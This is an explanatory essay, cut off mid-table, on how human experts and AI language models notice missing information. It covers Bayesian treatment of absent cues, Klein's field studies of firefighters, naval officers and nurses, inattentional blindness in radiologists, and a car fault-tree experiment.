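# Can AI systems learn to notice missing information the way experts do?

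## What it means to notice that something is missing

People learn about a situation from what fails to happen as well as from what happens. An absent cue is something a person expected whose failure to appear is informative. Some psychologists who study expertise call this a "negative cue." Experienced professionals sometimes act on such cues. Whether AI systems can learn to do the same matters more as people give them incomplete records, questions and instructions.

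The standard example comes from *Silver Blaze*, Arthur Conan Doyle's 1892 Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears from its stable at night, and its trainer, Straker, is found dead on the moor. Suspicion falls on a stranger. Holmes draws the police inspector's attention to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". The inspector objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes answers that this was the curious incident. Someone had come in and led out the horse, yet the stable dog did not bark enough to wake two lads in the loft. Holmes concludes that the visitor must have been someone the dog knew well, and it turns out to have been Straker.

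Gregory and Holmes both knew that the dog had stayed quiet that night. Gregory was working with a frame, a story that makes sense of a situation and determines what counts as evidence. In his frame, an outsider had stolen the horse, and the dog's silence seemed unremarkable.

### When silence is evidence

The story contains no probabilities, so suppose some. Before he thinks about the dog, Holmes puts the chance that the intruder was a stranger at 0.8, which is fair enough, since he admits that he set out for Devonshire convinced of Simpson's guilt. The dog barks at strangers 95% of the time and at people it knows 10% of the time. Silence then has a probability of 0.05 if the intruder was a stranger and 0.90 if he was not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

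P(stranger | silence) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18

Now make the dog lazier, so that it barks at strangers only 30% of the time, and leave everything else alone:

P(stranger | silence) = (0.8 × 0.70) / (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 0.76

The first dog's silence overturns the case against Simpson, while the second dog's barely weakens it. The absence of a cue is evidence only to the extent that one account of events makes the cue more likely than the other does. If the dog barked at everybody 95% of the time, its silence would be very surprising but would still leave the probability of a stranger at 0.8. A cue can also be useful evidence when it appears and nearly useless when it does not. A bark from the lazy dog, for example, would have raised the probability of a stranger to 0.92.

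Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever three conditions hold. The person must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must take into account everything else they know. To illustrate the last condition, Stephens notes that a lack of bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is normally a sign that no bear has come by, but it is no sign at all if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. The argument shows only the direction in which absence should shift belief. The size of the shift depends on the probabilities, as with the two dogs.

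The slogan's history supports this. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a dispute among geologists in the 1890s over how foreign boulders had reached Britain. In 1895 one of them credited the phrase to his colleague Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence, reasoning that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces all over the country, and hardly any had been found.

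Brewer thinks the probabilistic account leaves something out. Some geologists infer that the Earth's plates were not moving in certain remote periods because rocks that form only when plates move are missing from those periods, even though nobody can confidently expect such rocks to survive that long. Brewer defends the practice because it leads researchers to test their assumptions, such as how fast erosion destroys each kind of rock. That seems a good reason to investigate a gap but a poor reason to believe anything about its cause, so the probabilistic account of the evidence still holds. The example does show that a person who notices a gap can either draw a conclusion or investigate, and that investigating may be sensible even when the absence is weak evidence.

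An inference from silence also depends on whether someone would have heard the sound. Holmes arrived days later, so the listeners were two sleeping lads, not Holmes himself, as Stephens has it. Suppose the lads sleep through half of all barks. With the alert dog, the chance of an undisturbed night after a stranger's visit then rises from 0.05 to about 0.53, and the probability of a stranger falls only to 0.69, instead of 0.18.

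Mazor's *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* is mainly about this dependence. Mazor argues that to judge that something is absent, people must know that they would have noticed it had it been there. This takes some knowledge of their own perception, attention and memory, much of which they could not put into words. For example, a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell, smells nothing. The shop may have none, or the shopper's nose may be blocked. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin, smells it perfectly well, and becomes more confident that there are no durians, having learned only that their nose works.

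Even when someone points an absence out, people tend to give it too little weight. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 126 students problems about two decks of cards. Each card carried some letters from a small set, and a table showed how common each letter was in each deck. The experimenters listed the letters present on one card and the letters missing from it, then asked which deck it had probably come from. The present letters favoured one deck and the missing letters the other. The students relied too much on the present letters, and this largely determined their answers, even in a version whose table showed only how often each letter was missing. Psychologists call this a feature-positive effect. The problems listed the missing letters, so the students didn't have to notice them, and the difficulty lay wholly in using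 them.

Card puzzles for students differ from professional work, and Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier study, from 1981, that had tested the point directly in a real clinic. The physicians in that study did not significantly undervalue absent symptoms. However, the investigators warned that the absence of one symptom might have regularly coincided with the presence of another, so the physicians could have been relying on the symptom they saw.

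### Four kinds of gap

"Noticing what is missing" covers several rather different tasks. The most useful way to separate them is to ask what could reveal the gap.

Sometimes a complete original is available. Suppose an editor has the full text of a poem and a copy from which someone has cut three lines. The editor can find the missing lines by comparing the two, without understanding the poem.

A checker can also find a gap by comparing a text with its source, such as a doctor's note with a recording of the consultation. Comparison alone is not enough, because a good note leaves out most of what the doctor and patient said. The checker also has to decide which of the missing details belonged in the note. Only those are omissions, meaning information that should be in a text but is not.

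A reader can also notice a gap from what a task requires, without a second document. Suppose someone asks for the area of a rectangle but gives the length of only one side. Anyone who tries to calculate the area will find that they need the other side's length too. That length is a missing premise, a fact without which the question has no determinate answer. A sensible response is either abstention (declining to answer because the information is insufficient) or a clarifying question that asks for the missing fact before going on.

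Finally, a gap may be noticeable only to someone who knows from experience what normally happens. Holmes recognized that a bark was missing because he knew how dogs behave when strangers walk into stables. He had no second record of that night to compare with the first, and nothing in the task of finding a thief calls for a barking dog. Similarly, a ward nurse may grow uneasy when a laboratory that always telephones by noon has not called, even though the chart has no blank space for the call.

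The expert skill in question is noticing this last kind of gap, by comparison with experience. The following sections cover two cases about human experts and six about AI systems, and what a score means depends on which kind of gap the case involves. A system that finds every cut line with the original in front of it has shown that it can compare two texts, but not that it would notice something missing when it had only experience to compare against.

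The kinds also differ in how exact the expectation is. Mazor uses the alphabet as an example. A missing J is easy to notice between I and K, but in a scatter of letters, readers have to search for it and may still doubt that it is missing. An original provides an exact expectation for every line, while experience usually provides a looser one, such as that there should have been a call, more smoke, or a complaint by now. Some cases involve two kinds. A physician who checks a note against a recording uses the recording to find what the note lacks and experience to judge whether the omission matters.

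### Where experts get their expectations

Naturalistic decision-making is the research field that has paid most attention to this skill. It studies how experienced people make decisions in real settings, often with little time, poor information and high stakes. The psychologist Gary Klein (2008) writes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the field began in the 1980s as a reaction to laboratory work. Decision researchers had shown that people do not list their options, assign them probabilities and values, and choose the best, but had much less to say about what people do instead. So a number of researchers, several with funding from the US Army, went out to study naval commanders, nuclear plant operators, anaesthesiologists, nurses and others whose jobs involve making decisions. They held their first conference in 1989.

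Klein based his recognition-primed decision model on interviews with fire commanders about difficult incidents. In this model, an experienced commander knows many patterns and matches the current fire to one of them. The pattern includes cues to watch, sensible goals, a typical course of action, and expectancies, which are beliefs, often unspoken, about what should happen next if the commander has read the situation correctly. The commander then imagines the typical action playing out and adopts it if it seems to work, without comparing it with others. By Klein's count, this describes about 80 to 90 percent of the decisions in the interviews. Because the interviews were about past events, they depend on what commanders could recall and explain of a partly unconscious process.

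In the model, commanders notice absent cues because they have expectancies. If events violate these, including when an expected event fails to occur, the commander stops to reassess the situation and look for more information. A novice who has no pattern to draw on has no expectancy, and so no reason to notice that the event is missing. Klein's field studies contain several incidents in which an expected event did not occur.

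It is less clear how a person comes to notice the violation. Van Gelder, reviewing two short popular pieces by Klein on noticing missing events, summarizes their advice as having experience and keeping an active, curious mindset, and objects that the second point is little more than another name for noticing things. The objection is fair to those pieces. The recognition-primed model is better because it explains where the expectation comes from, but it too offers little explanation of why one expert notices a missing sound or report and another with similar experience does not. Anyone who hopes to build the skill into a machine, or test a machine for it, faces the same difficulty.

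### Detection rates and false alarms

Measuring how well a person or system notices missing information takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of incomplete cases in which the gap is flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of complete cases wrongly flagged as having one. A checker that flags every record has a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags none has a false-alarm rate of zero, but both are useless. A checker that flags records at random half the time will catch half of all gaps and flag half of all complete records, so a detection rate of 50% could reflect real skill or none at all.

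The stable dog is a detector of strangers, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its bark is informative because the first rate is much higher than the second. If both rates were 95%, hearing the dog bark would not help us judge whether a stranger was there.

In signal detection theory, the standard model in the psychology of perception, an observer receives evidence of varying strength and answers "yes" when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct detections and more false alarms without improving the observer's perception. An AI system that flags more gaps than another may therefore be better at perceiving them, or it may just have a lower threshold. Telling which requires measuring both how often each system flags real gaps and how often it flags gaps that don't exist. A test made up entirely of incomplete cases can't show the difference,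 because a system that flagged every case would get the top score.

The reliability of a checker's flags also depends on how common gaps are. Suppose a checker catches 90% of records with gaps and wrongly flags 10% of complete ones. If 50 of 1,000 records have a gap, it flags 45 of them and 95 of the 950 complete records, so about two flags in three are mistaken. If 500 of the records had gaps, nine flags in ten would be right. A system that does well on a test in which half the records have gaps may therefore frustrate staff at a hospital where few do.

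### How a language model reads a text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate it one token at a time. An operation called attention relates the tokens to one another. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it, normally itself and those before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the corresponding values using those weights. This lets the word "it" take in information from the noun it refers to, several lines back. The model repeats the operation in many layers before it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Every key belongs to a token in the text, so a deleted line has no keys. One proposed explanation for models'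 errors on AbsenceBench, a test in which they look for deleted lines, is that attention cannot represent a gap. Models do form expectations of a sort, since after the letters H and I a model will give J a high probability. If K comes next, the mismatch may or may not affect what the model writes after it.

Many recent models generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before giving an answer. Attention can draw on these tokens as it does on the rest of the text, which may help a model notice what is missing. If the model writes that a hospital discharge letter ought to list the patient's medicines, the expected item is now in the text, with its own keys, and the model can check the letter against it. But the model has to write that sentence first, and reasoning at length about what the letter does contain would not help it find the omission.

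## Field studies of experts: a missile no other ship reported and a newborn who looked wrong

The clearest example of an expert noticing missing information in the field research comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A US Navy commander aboard an Aegis cruiser, a warship with advanced air defences, received a report that the Iraqis had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He quickly prepared his crew to defend the ship, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about the missile. If one had been in the air, every ship nearby should have been detecting it and alerting the others. He decided that the report was probably wrong and turned most of his attention to other matters, but kept the ship in a defensive posture. There was no missile. The incident appears in *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), a study of how people first suspect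 that events are going wrong.

How strongly the other ships' silence counted against a missile depends on how reliably they would have reported one. Suppose the commander thought the report had a 50% chance of being true, four other ships were nearby, and each had a 70% chance of sending a warning about a real missile in the time he waited. If the ships acted independently, the probability that all four would stay silent after a real launch is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, so their silence would lower the probability of a missile from 50% to under 1%. But if there was also a 10% chance that a jammed channel was blocking every message, the probability of a missile would still be about 10%. With numbers like these, it made sense for the commander to doubt the report but keep the crew ready.

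Klein's best-known case also involves an absent cue, along with other cues. *Sources of power* (Klein, 1998) describes a fire lieutenant who led his hose crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed it twice, and it roared back each time. They then retreated a few steps. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong, though he couldn't say what, and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

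The lieutenant attributed his escape to extrasensory perception. According to a retelling in Fire Engineering, Klein then took him back over the events repeatedly for two hours, which brought out three surprises: the water had too little effect, the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire was very quiet. The floor had been muffling the noise from below. Quiet alone would have meant little, since a small fire makes less noise than a big one, but this fire was too quiet for its heat. Klein thinks the lieutenant had trouble explaining himself partly because he was "reacting to things that were not happening". That is true of the missing noise and the water's missing effect, but the lieutenant could feel the heat, and we don't know whether he would have left if the fire had been louder.

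In the newborn's case, the expert relied mainly on signs that were present. An experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. Towards the end of a shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed that his temperature was unstable, and his heel was still bleeding several minutes after a colleague had pricked it for a blood sample. When the nurse asked how he was doing, the trainee said he seemed sleepy. The nurse immediately fetched the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

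The trainee had most of the same signs in front of her. She had even noticed that the baby's temperature had dropped over four readings in a row, but she thought he was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her supervisor saw the drop as one of several signs that he was ill. The closest the case comes to a missing cue is that the baby's heel was still bleeding when it should have stopped. The case is therefore weak evidence that experts notice what is missing, but good evidence that two people can look at the same facts and only one of them see a problem, which the skill depends on.

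### How a frame leads to doubt

Klein and colleagues explain such cases with their data/frame model, in which people build a frame from data while the frame guides their search for more data. Recognizing familiar patterns, as the fire commanders did, is one way to get a frame quickly.

The Exocet incident shows how this can lead someone to notice an absence:

1. Experience supplies the frame. The commander knew what happens when someone fires a missile at a group of ships, and the report fitted that pattern.
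2. The frame yields an expectancy. If a missile was coming, the other ships would soon be reporting it.
3. Events violate the expectancy. The messages did not come.
4. The violation raises doubt about the frame. A false report would explain the silence better than a real missile would.

In *Insight*, a 2011 talk, Klein said that a frame "gives you expectancies so that you can be surprised". The lieutenant's case shows that the fourth step does not require a better frame. He did not know about the basement when he left the house. He left because he had realized that he no longer understood the fire.

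The trainee nurse also had a frame, that the baby was merely cold, and she could have tested it. If it was right, turning up the heat should have warmed him, so a further drop in temperature would have counted against it. The incident account does not make clear how many of the four readings came after she raised the heat. Still, beginners as well as experts can discover that a frame is wrong by asking what should happen next and checking whether it does.

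A violated expectancy can lead people to doubt their frame, but they can also preserve it by explaining the anomaly away. The commander could have told himself that the other crews were busy, or that his radio was faulty. Experience may make this easier, because an expert can think of more explanations. Klein and colleagues cite studies of operators in nuclear plants and steel mills who held on to an early, plausible reading of an emergency after the evidence contradicted it. The people who worked out what was wrong were often newly arrived staff who had not shared the original reading.

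The numbered steps also simplify the theory, because Klein and colleagues suspect that in subtle cases, noticing the cue and changing the frame are the same mental act. They argue that the trainee could probably tell mottled skin from normal skin, but had no mental picture of a septic baby that would make the mottling significant. When her supervisor saw the mottled skin, she was already seeing a baby in trouble, with no separate step of reasoning. The title of Klein and Hoffman's 1993 chapter on the perceptual side of expertise, "Seeing the invisible", fits this kind of cue, which is in plain view but which most people miss.

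If a person must already half suspect a problem to notice its signs, the signs cannot fully explain the suspicion. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and trace it to a puzzle that the philosopher Höffding raised in 1889 about how anyone can recognize a thing before knowing what it is. They answer that recognition does not work only from the bottom up, with raw data first and meaning later. That is plausible, but it does not explain why people abandon a frame on one occasion and keep it on another.

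### Why discrepancies do not simply add up

The main rival account in 2004 was Cowan's 1986 model, in which small discrepancies between what a person observes and what they want accumulate in the background. When the discrepancies pass a threshold, the person notices them and then judges whether the situation is a problem. Cowan did not derive the model from data on real incidents.

Klein and colleagues accept much of what Cowan wrote about the factors that influence people, but they object to the core of the model. They argue that the discrepancies that matter are between what people observe and what they expect, more than between what they observe and what they want. The Exocet incident strongly supports them. No commander wants to hear four ships confirm that a missile is on its way, so a detector that compared events with his wishes would have found nothing wrong with the silence. The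 silence was a discrepancy only because the report had led him to expect confirmation.

Their second objection is that someone has to recognize a discrepancy, such as a falling temperature, before it can be added to a total, and recognizing it is often the hard part. They also do not think the total grows smoothly. A person who has explained away several small anomalies may become more committed to the mistaken frame, until some piece of evidence suddenly overturns it. This leads to the testable prediction that a conclusive piece of evidence should have less effect on people who have first met a series of minor anomalies they could explain away. Under a simple accumulation model, those people should be closer to the threshold and easier to convince.

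The nurse's case is weaker evidence than Klein and colleagues suggest. By the time she called the doctor she had collected at least five signs, which looks much like accumulation. They reply that she detected the problem at first glance, and that the later signs mattered because they fitted a pattern, not because there were many. They may well be right, but the only evidence for the order of her thoughts is her own later account. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that in some incidents several anomalies together triggered the alarm. They describe this as consistent with Cowan's model, yet conclude that none of their cases fitted it. With this kind of evidence, it would be hard to distinguish their model from a version of Cowan's in which signs are weighted by experience.

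### Where the stories come from

Most of these accounts come from the critical decision method, an interview technique that Klein and others developed from the "critical incident" method of the 1950s. The interviewer asks an experienced person to briefly describe a challenging incident. The two then build a timeline, go through it to identify the key judgments, and establish what information the person had at each one. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened if some detail had been different. Interviewers have a guide but do not ask everyone the same questions in the same order. They ask what information people remember using, and avoid asking why they made a decision, because people often cannot say.

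For *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects. The people interviewed for those projects included naval officers, radar plane crews, 19 neonatal nurses, 37 weather forecasters and 26 fire commanders. The researchers added five new interviews with forest firefighters and three with surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions.

Klein and colleagues reviewed a thousand incidents to generate hypotheses, not to test them, so they did not code the incidents or count how many fell into each category. They also concentrated on the subtle cases, which they found the most interesting. The review therefore does not show what share of the incidents involved an absent cue, or how often experts notice one. The method does allow counting. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, an earlier report by Klein and Calderwood, found evidence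 in less than 12% of cases that a fire commander compared two or more options. A similar count of absent cues would have been a useful start.

Even a full count would provide little evidence of accuracy, because of how the incidents were collected. Klein writes of the firefighter interviews that "We were asking for their best stories". People are more likely to remember, and to tell a visiting psychologist about, the night they left a building just before the floor collapsed than a night they left and nothing happened.

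*Problem detection* describes another nurse, who suspected low blood sugar in a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. A quick test put the level in the acceptable range. She repeated the test several times, each time suspecting that the strips were faulty or that she had made a mistake, and finally got a laboratory technician to run a proper test. The blood sugar was 25, far below the critical level of 45. She was right, but Klein and colleagues elsewhere describe the same behavior, holding on to a first impression and explaining away contrary results, as the way experts go wrong. The only difference is the outcome. To know whether nurses should trust such suspicions, we would also need to know how often a nurse distrusted a good test and was mistaken. The collection has no count of those cases, and it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

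### A memory that the radar tape did not support

The other weakness is that the interviews rely on memory. Klein and colleagues say they treat them as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. For one incident in *Sources of Power*, researchers could check the account against a recording.

Near the end of the Gulf War, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was in charge of air defence on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, some 20 miles off Kuwait. He saw a radar blip coming off the coast and believed within seconds that it was a Silkworm, an Iraqi missile as large as a bus. American A-6 aircraft had been flying over the same area, and their blips had the same size and speed. A friendly aircraft can be recognised by its own radar signal or by the electronic reply that identifies it, and Riley had neither. However, returning pilots usually kept their radar off, and many were late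 in switching the identification system back on, so he could conclude almost nothing from the absence of either signal.

Only altitude could distinguish a Silkworm missile from an A-6, and the ship needed a second radar to measure it. After about 44 seconds, that radar put the object at 1,000 feet, lower than the A-6s flew. Riley fired and destroyed it. The object was a Silkworm, but the crew spent the next four hours worrying that they had shot down an American plane.

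Riley told his interviewers that the blip had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast, but experts who reviewed the tape found no acceleration. Rob Ellis, a British defence researcher, eventually worked out a likely explanation. The radar could not pick out objects over land, and ground clutter hides a missile at 1,000 feet for longer than an aircraft at 3,000. The missile's blip therefore first appeared farther out to sea than usual, as if it had covered the distance very fast. If Ellis is right, Riley recognized the missile partly because no blip had appeared at the point where the A-6s normally came into view.

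This incident is the most instructive because it was taped, and it should lower confidence in the others. Fires and hospital wards are rarely recorded this way. Two hours of questioning by a psychologist who expects to find cues may help a lieutenant remember what he sensed, but it may also lead him to construct a sensible story that he then remembers. The quiet of the basement fire fits the physics very well, though acceleration also seemed to explain the missile incident well until someone measured it.

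### What the nurse studies add

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of neonatal nurses who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. When the researchers took the nurses through specific incidents, they identified many warning signs, including some that no medical or nursing publication had described. Several were the reverse of what doctors look for in an infected adult. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff.

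This is better evidence than the basement fire, since nurses who had never worked together gave similar answers, and they could not have copied unpublished cues from a textbook. It shows that experts can know things their profession has not written down. But the nurses' agreement doesn't measure how well each cue predicts infection, and nurses who shared a mistake would also have agreed.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method to compare nurses with different amounts of experience. This study focused on necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel in premature babies and whose early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five less experienced nurses. The experts had spent an average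 of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others an average of two. She was surprised to find few differences between the groups in how they assessed the babies.

Her explanation is that even the less experienced group had too much experience. All five had at least two years of nursing experience, which may be enough to learn good strategies for this disease. The trainee in the sepsis case was still in orientation and had much less experience. With only five people in one group, the study could also have missed a real difference. And it compared what nurses said about their strategies, not how many sick babies they caught. Two people can describe the same strategy and differ greatly in how well they carry it out. Even so, the study does not support the belief that it takes a decade to learn what to look for.

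Militello asked each nurse for a correct suspicion, a hunch that proved wrong, and a case in which the nurse had missed the early signs or blamed another problem. That is more balanced than asking for a best story, though it still does not produce rates. She also listed about 18 signs that nurses use, and only one, "no bowel sounds", is worded as an absence. It is one of the late signs, which call for immediate attention. Nearly all the others are things a nurse can see, feel or measure, such as a swelling belly, a change of colour or blood in the stool. For this disease at least, experienced nurses described relying mostly on signs that were present.

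### Curiosity and alertness

Van Gelder says that Klein's popular advice, to be experienced and curious, is close to circular, and complains that Klein says hardly anything about how to become either. The 2004 study gives a fuller answer, but only part of it avoids the objection.

Besides expertise, Klein and colleagues point to stance, a person's general orientation to the situation, which can range from denial that anything could go wrong to hysteria over trivial signs. They judged that in half of the incidents with neonatal nurses, the nurse's vigilance had helped her see what early cues meant. But anyone who spots a problem early will look vigilant afterwards. Unless researchers measure alertness before the event, or manipulate it in an experiment as Klein and colleagues recommend, calling a nurse alert adds little to saying that she noticed the problem.

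Before the attack, Riley had imagined himself as an Iraqi missile operator. Allied troops were about to overrun the launch site, so there was no reason to save the missiles, and the battleship USS *Missouri* was a large target close to shore. Riley concluded that this was the moment for the Iraqis to fire. Perhaps an hour before the launch he told his crew to be on their highest alert, and he repeated the warning a few minutes before it. Skilled weather forecasters do something similar when they start a shift by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that they will need to watch. Less skilled forecasters simply try to make the best estimate. In both cases the expert works out what might happen and so has an expectancy before the data arrive. People do this at a particular time, and an instructor can teach it.

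### When an expert's unease deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their joint article set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide, because mistaken intuitions can feel just like sound ones.

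By these standards, nurses and fire commanders do fairly well. They often learn soon whether a suspicion was correct, and infections and weakening floors tend to produce early signs. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do badly, because the outcomes can hardly be predicted from the information they have. Regular feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions came true.

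The Exocet commander's case is less clear, because few officers ever face a real anti-ship missile, so he can hardly have learned from long practice what a launch looks like. But he expected other ships to report a missile, and none had. A naval officer has many chances, in exercises and on patrol, to learn how quickly other ships pass on a warning, so his judgment may have been well founded even though the event was rare.

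Learning from absences is probably harder than learning from visible signs. Kahneman and Klein do not discuss the reason, but their conditions imply it. A nurse who misjudges a mottled baby can reconsider the mottling once the cultures return, but a nurse who never noticed that a call had failed to come may never connect the missing call with what happened later. Good outcomes can also mislead. The fire lieutenant believed that ESP had protected him throughout his career, so he had learned to trust his unease without learning what caused it. That leaves him badly placed to recognize a fire outside his experience. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports, where a crew might feel no unease at all.

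## Experiments in which experts overlook what is absent: a missing collarbone and a shortened fault tree

Experimenters, unlike interviewers, can show many experts the same gap and count how many notice it. The best-known example comes from chest X-rays. The radiologist Potchen had 162 people read a standard set of 60 chest films to measure how much readers differ (*Measuring performance in chest radiography*, 2000). Potchen also tested radiologists on a film of a patient with only one collarbone. About 60% of them failed to notice the missing one, according to the physician Jerome Groopman in *How Doctors Think* (2007). Most radiologists did notice when Potchen told them the films were from a search for cancer rather than an annual check-up. Groopman was writing for general readers, so the 60% figure is best taken as approximate.

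These radiologists knew what to expect. Everyone learns that people have two collarbones, and the one on the film showed where the other should be, so the expectation was nearly as exact as that of a J between I and K. Radiologists probably did better when searching for cancer because the instruction changed where they looked. Cancer can destroy bone, so a radiologist searching for it has more reason to check the skeleton than one confirming that a healthy person's lungs and heart are normal. A lower threshold for reporting problems is an unlikely explanation, since hardly anyone would report a missing collarbone on a film that shows two.

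Some radiologists may have noticed that the collarbone was missing and thought it not worth mentioning. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which only about 25% of radiological reports mentioned an extra rib that was visible on a scan taken for other purposes. An extra rib is usually harmless, so some radiologists may have seen it too and left it out. But if radiologists fail to report an extra bone about as often as a missing one, the collarbone's absence can't fully explain why they didn't report it.

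### What radiologists miss while looking for something else

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to another task. In a well-known demonstration, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

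Radiologists might reasonably ignore a gorilla in a lung scan, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues used abnormalities that any radiologist would want to report. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. The mass went unreported by 66% of them and the lymph nodes by 30%. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and the figures dropped to 3% and 10%. Hults and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the follow-up had a list of what they might find, so the mass was no longer unexpected and the study did not test inattentional blindness. That makes the follow-up useful here, because it shows that the mass was easy to see for radiologists who had some reason to look for it.

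Hospital readings show a similar difference. In a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

All these abnormalities were present in the images, so the studies are only indirect evidence about absent cues. They do show that experts can look at the right spot and still miss an abnormality. A missing object also can't catch the viewer's eye unless its absence breaks a pattern the viewer is already following.

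Experience seems to offer little protection against missing the unexpected. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), so the data are compatible with either no benefit from expertise or a substantial one. Some individual studies favour experts and others favour novices. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think this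 probably reflects skill, because analysts learn to filter out whatever does not help them match two prints.

Both results make sense if people learn from experience what is relevant, since a gun matters at a traffic stop but a gorilla doesn't matter to a fingerprint match. However, the pooled studies showed no notable difference between items that were relevant to the experts' field and items that were not, and among the radiologists searching for nodules, experience did not predict who would miss the breast mass. If relevance explains the results, it must be relevance to the immediate task rather than to the profession as a whole.

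### Branches cut from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of dams, reactors and other systems that they cannot test to destruction, and the estimates are unreliable if the tree is missing important branches. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, which were meant to be independent, because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst whose tree had no branch for a shared cause would have thought the loss of all five almost impossible.

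Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe their 1978 experiment on whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how 100 starting failures would divide among the branches. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two shortened trees, each with three named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

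Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". The shortened tree left out the first three branches, so students who fully allowed for them would have given "all other problems" the sum of all four figures, 46.8%. The students who saw this tree gave it 14.0%. They had moved 6.2 of the 39 percentage points from the missing branches, or about 16%.

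Even that overstates what the students noticed. Their answers had to add up to 100, so "other" would have grown even if they had never thought about starters or ignition. The four categories on the page had accounted for 61.1% of failures on the full tree. If the students had treated those four as the only causes and kept them in the same proportions, "other" would have become 7.8 / 61.1 = 12.8%, and the battery 26.4 / 61.1 = 43.2%. The students actually gave the battery 43.2%, so on average they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist.

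Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same task, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the first shortened one. The table shows the share each group gave to "other", the share it would have given if it had ignored the missing branches, and the share it should have given.

| Group | Share if they ignored the missing branches | Share they gave | Share they should have given |
|---|---|---|---|
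| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

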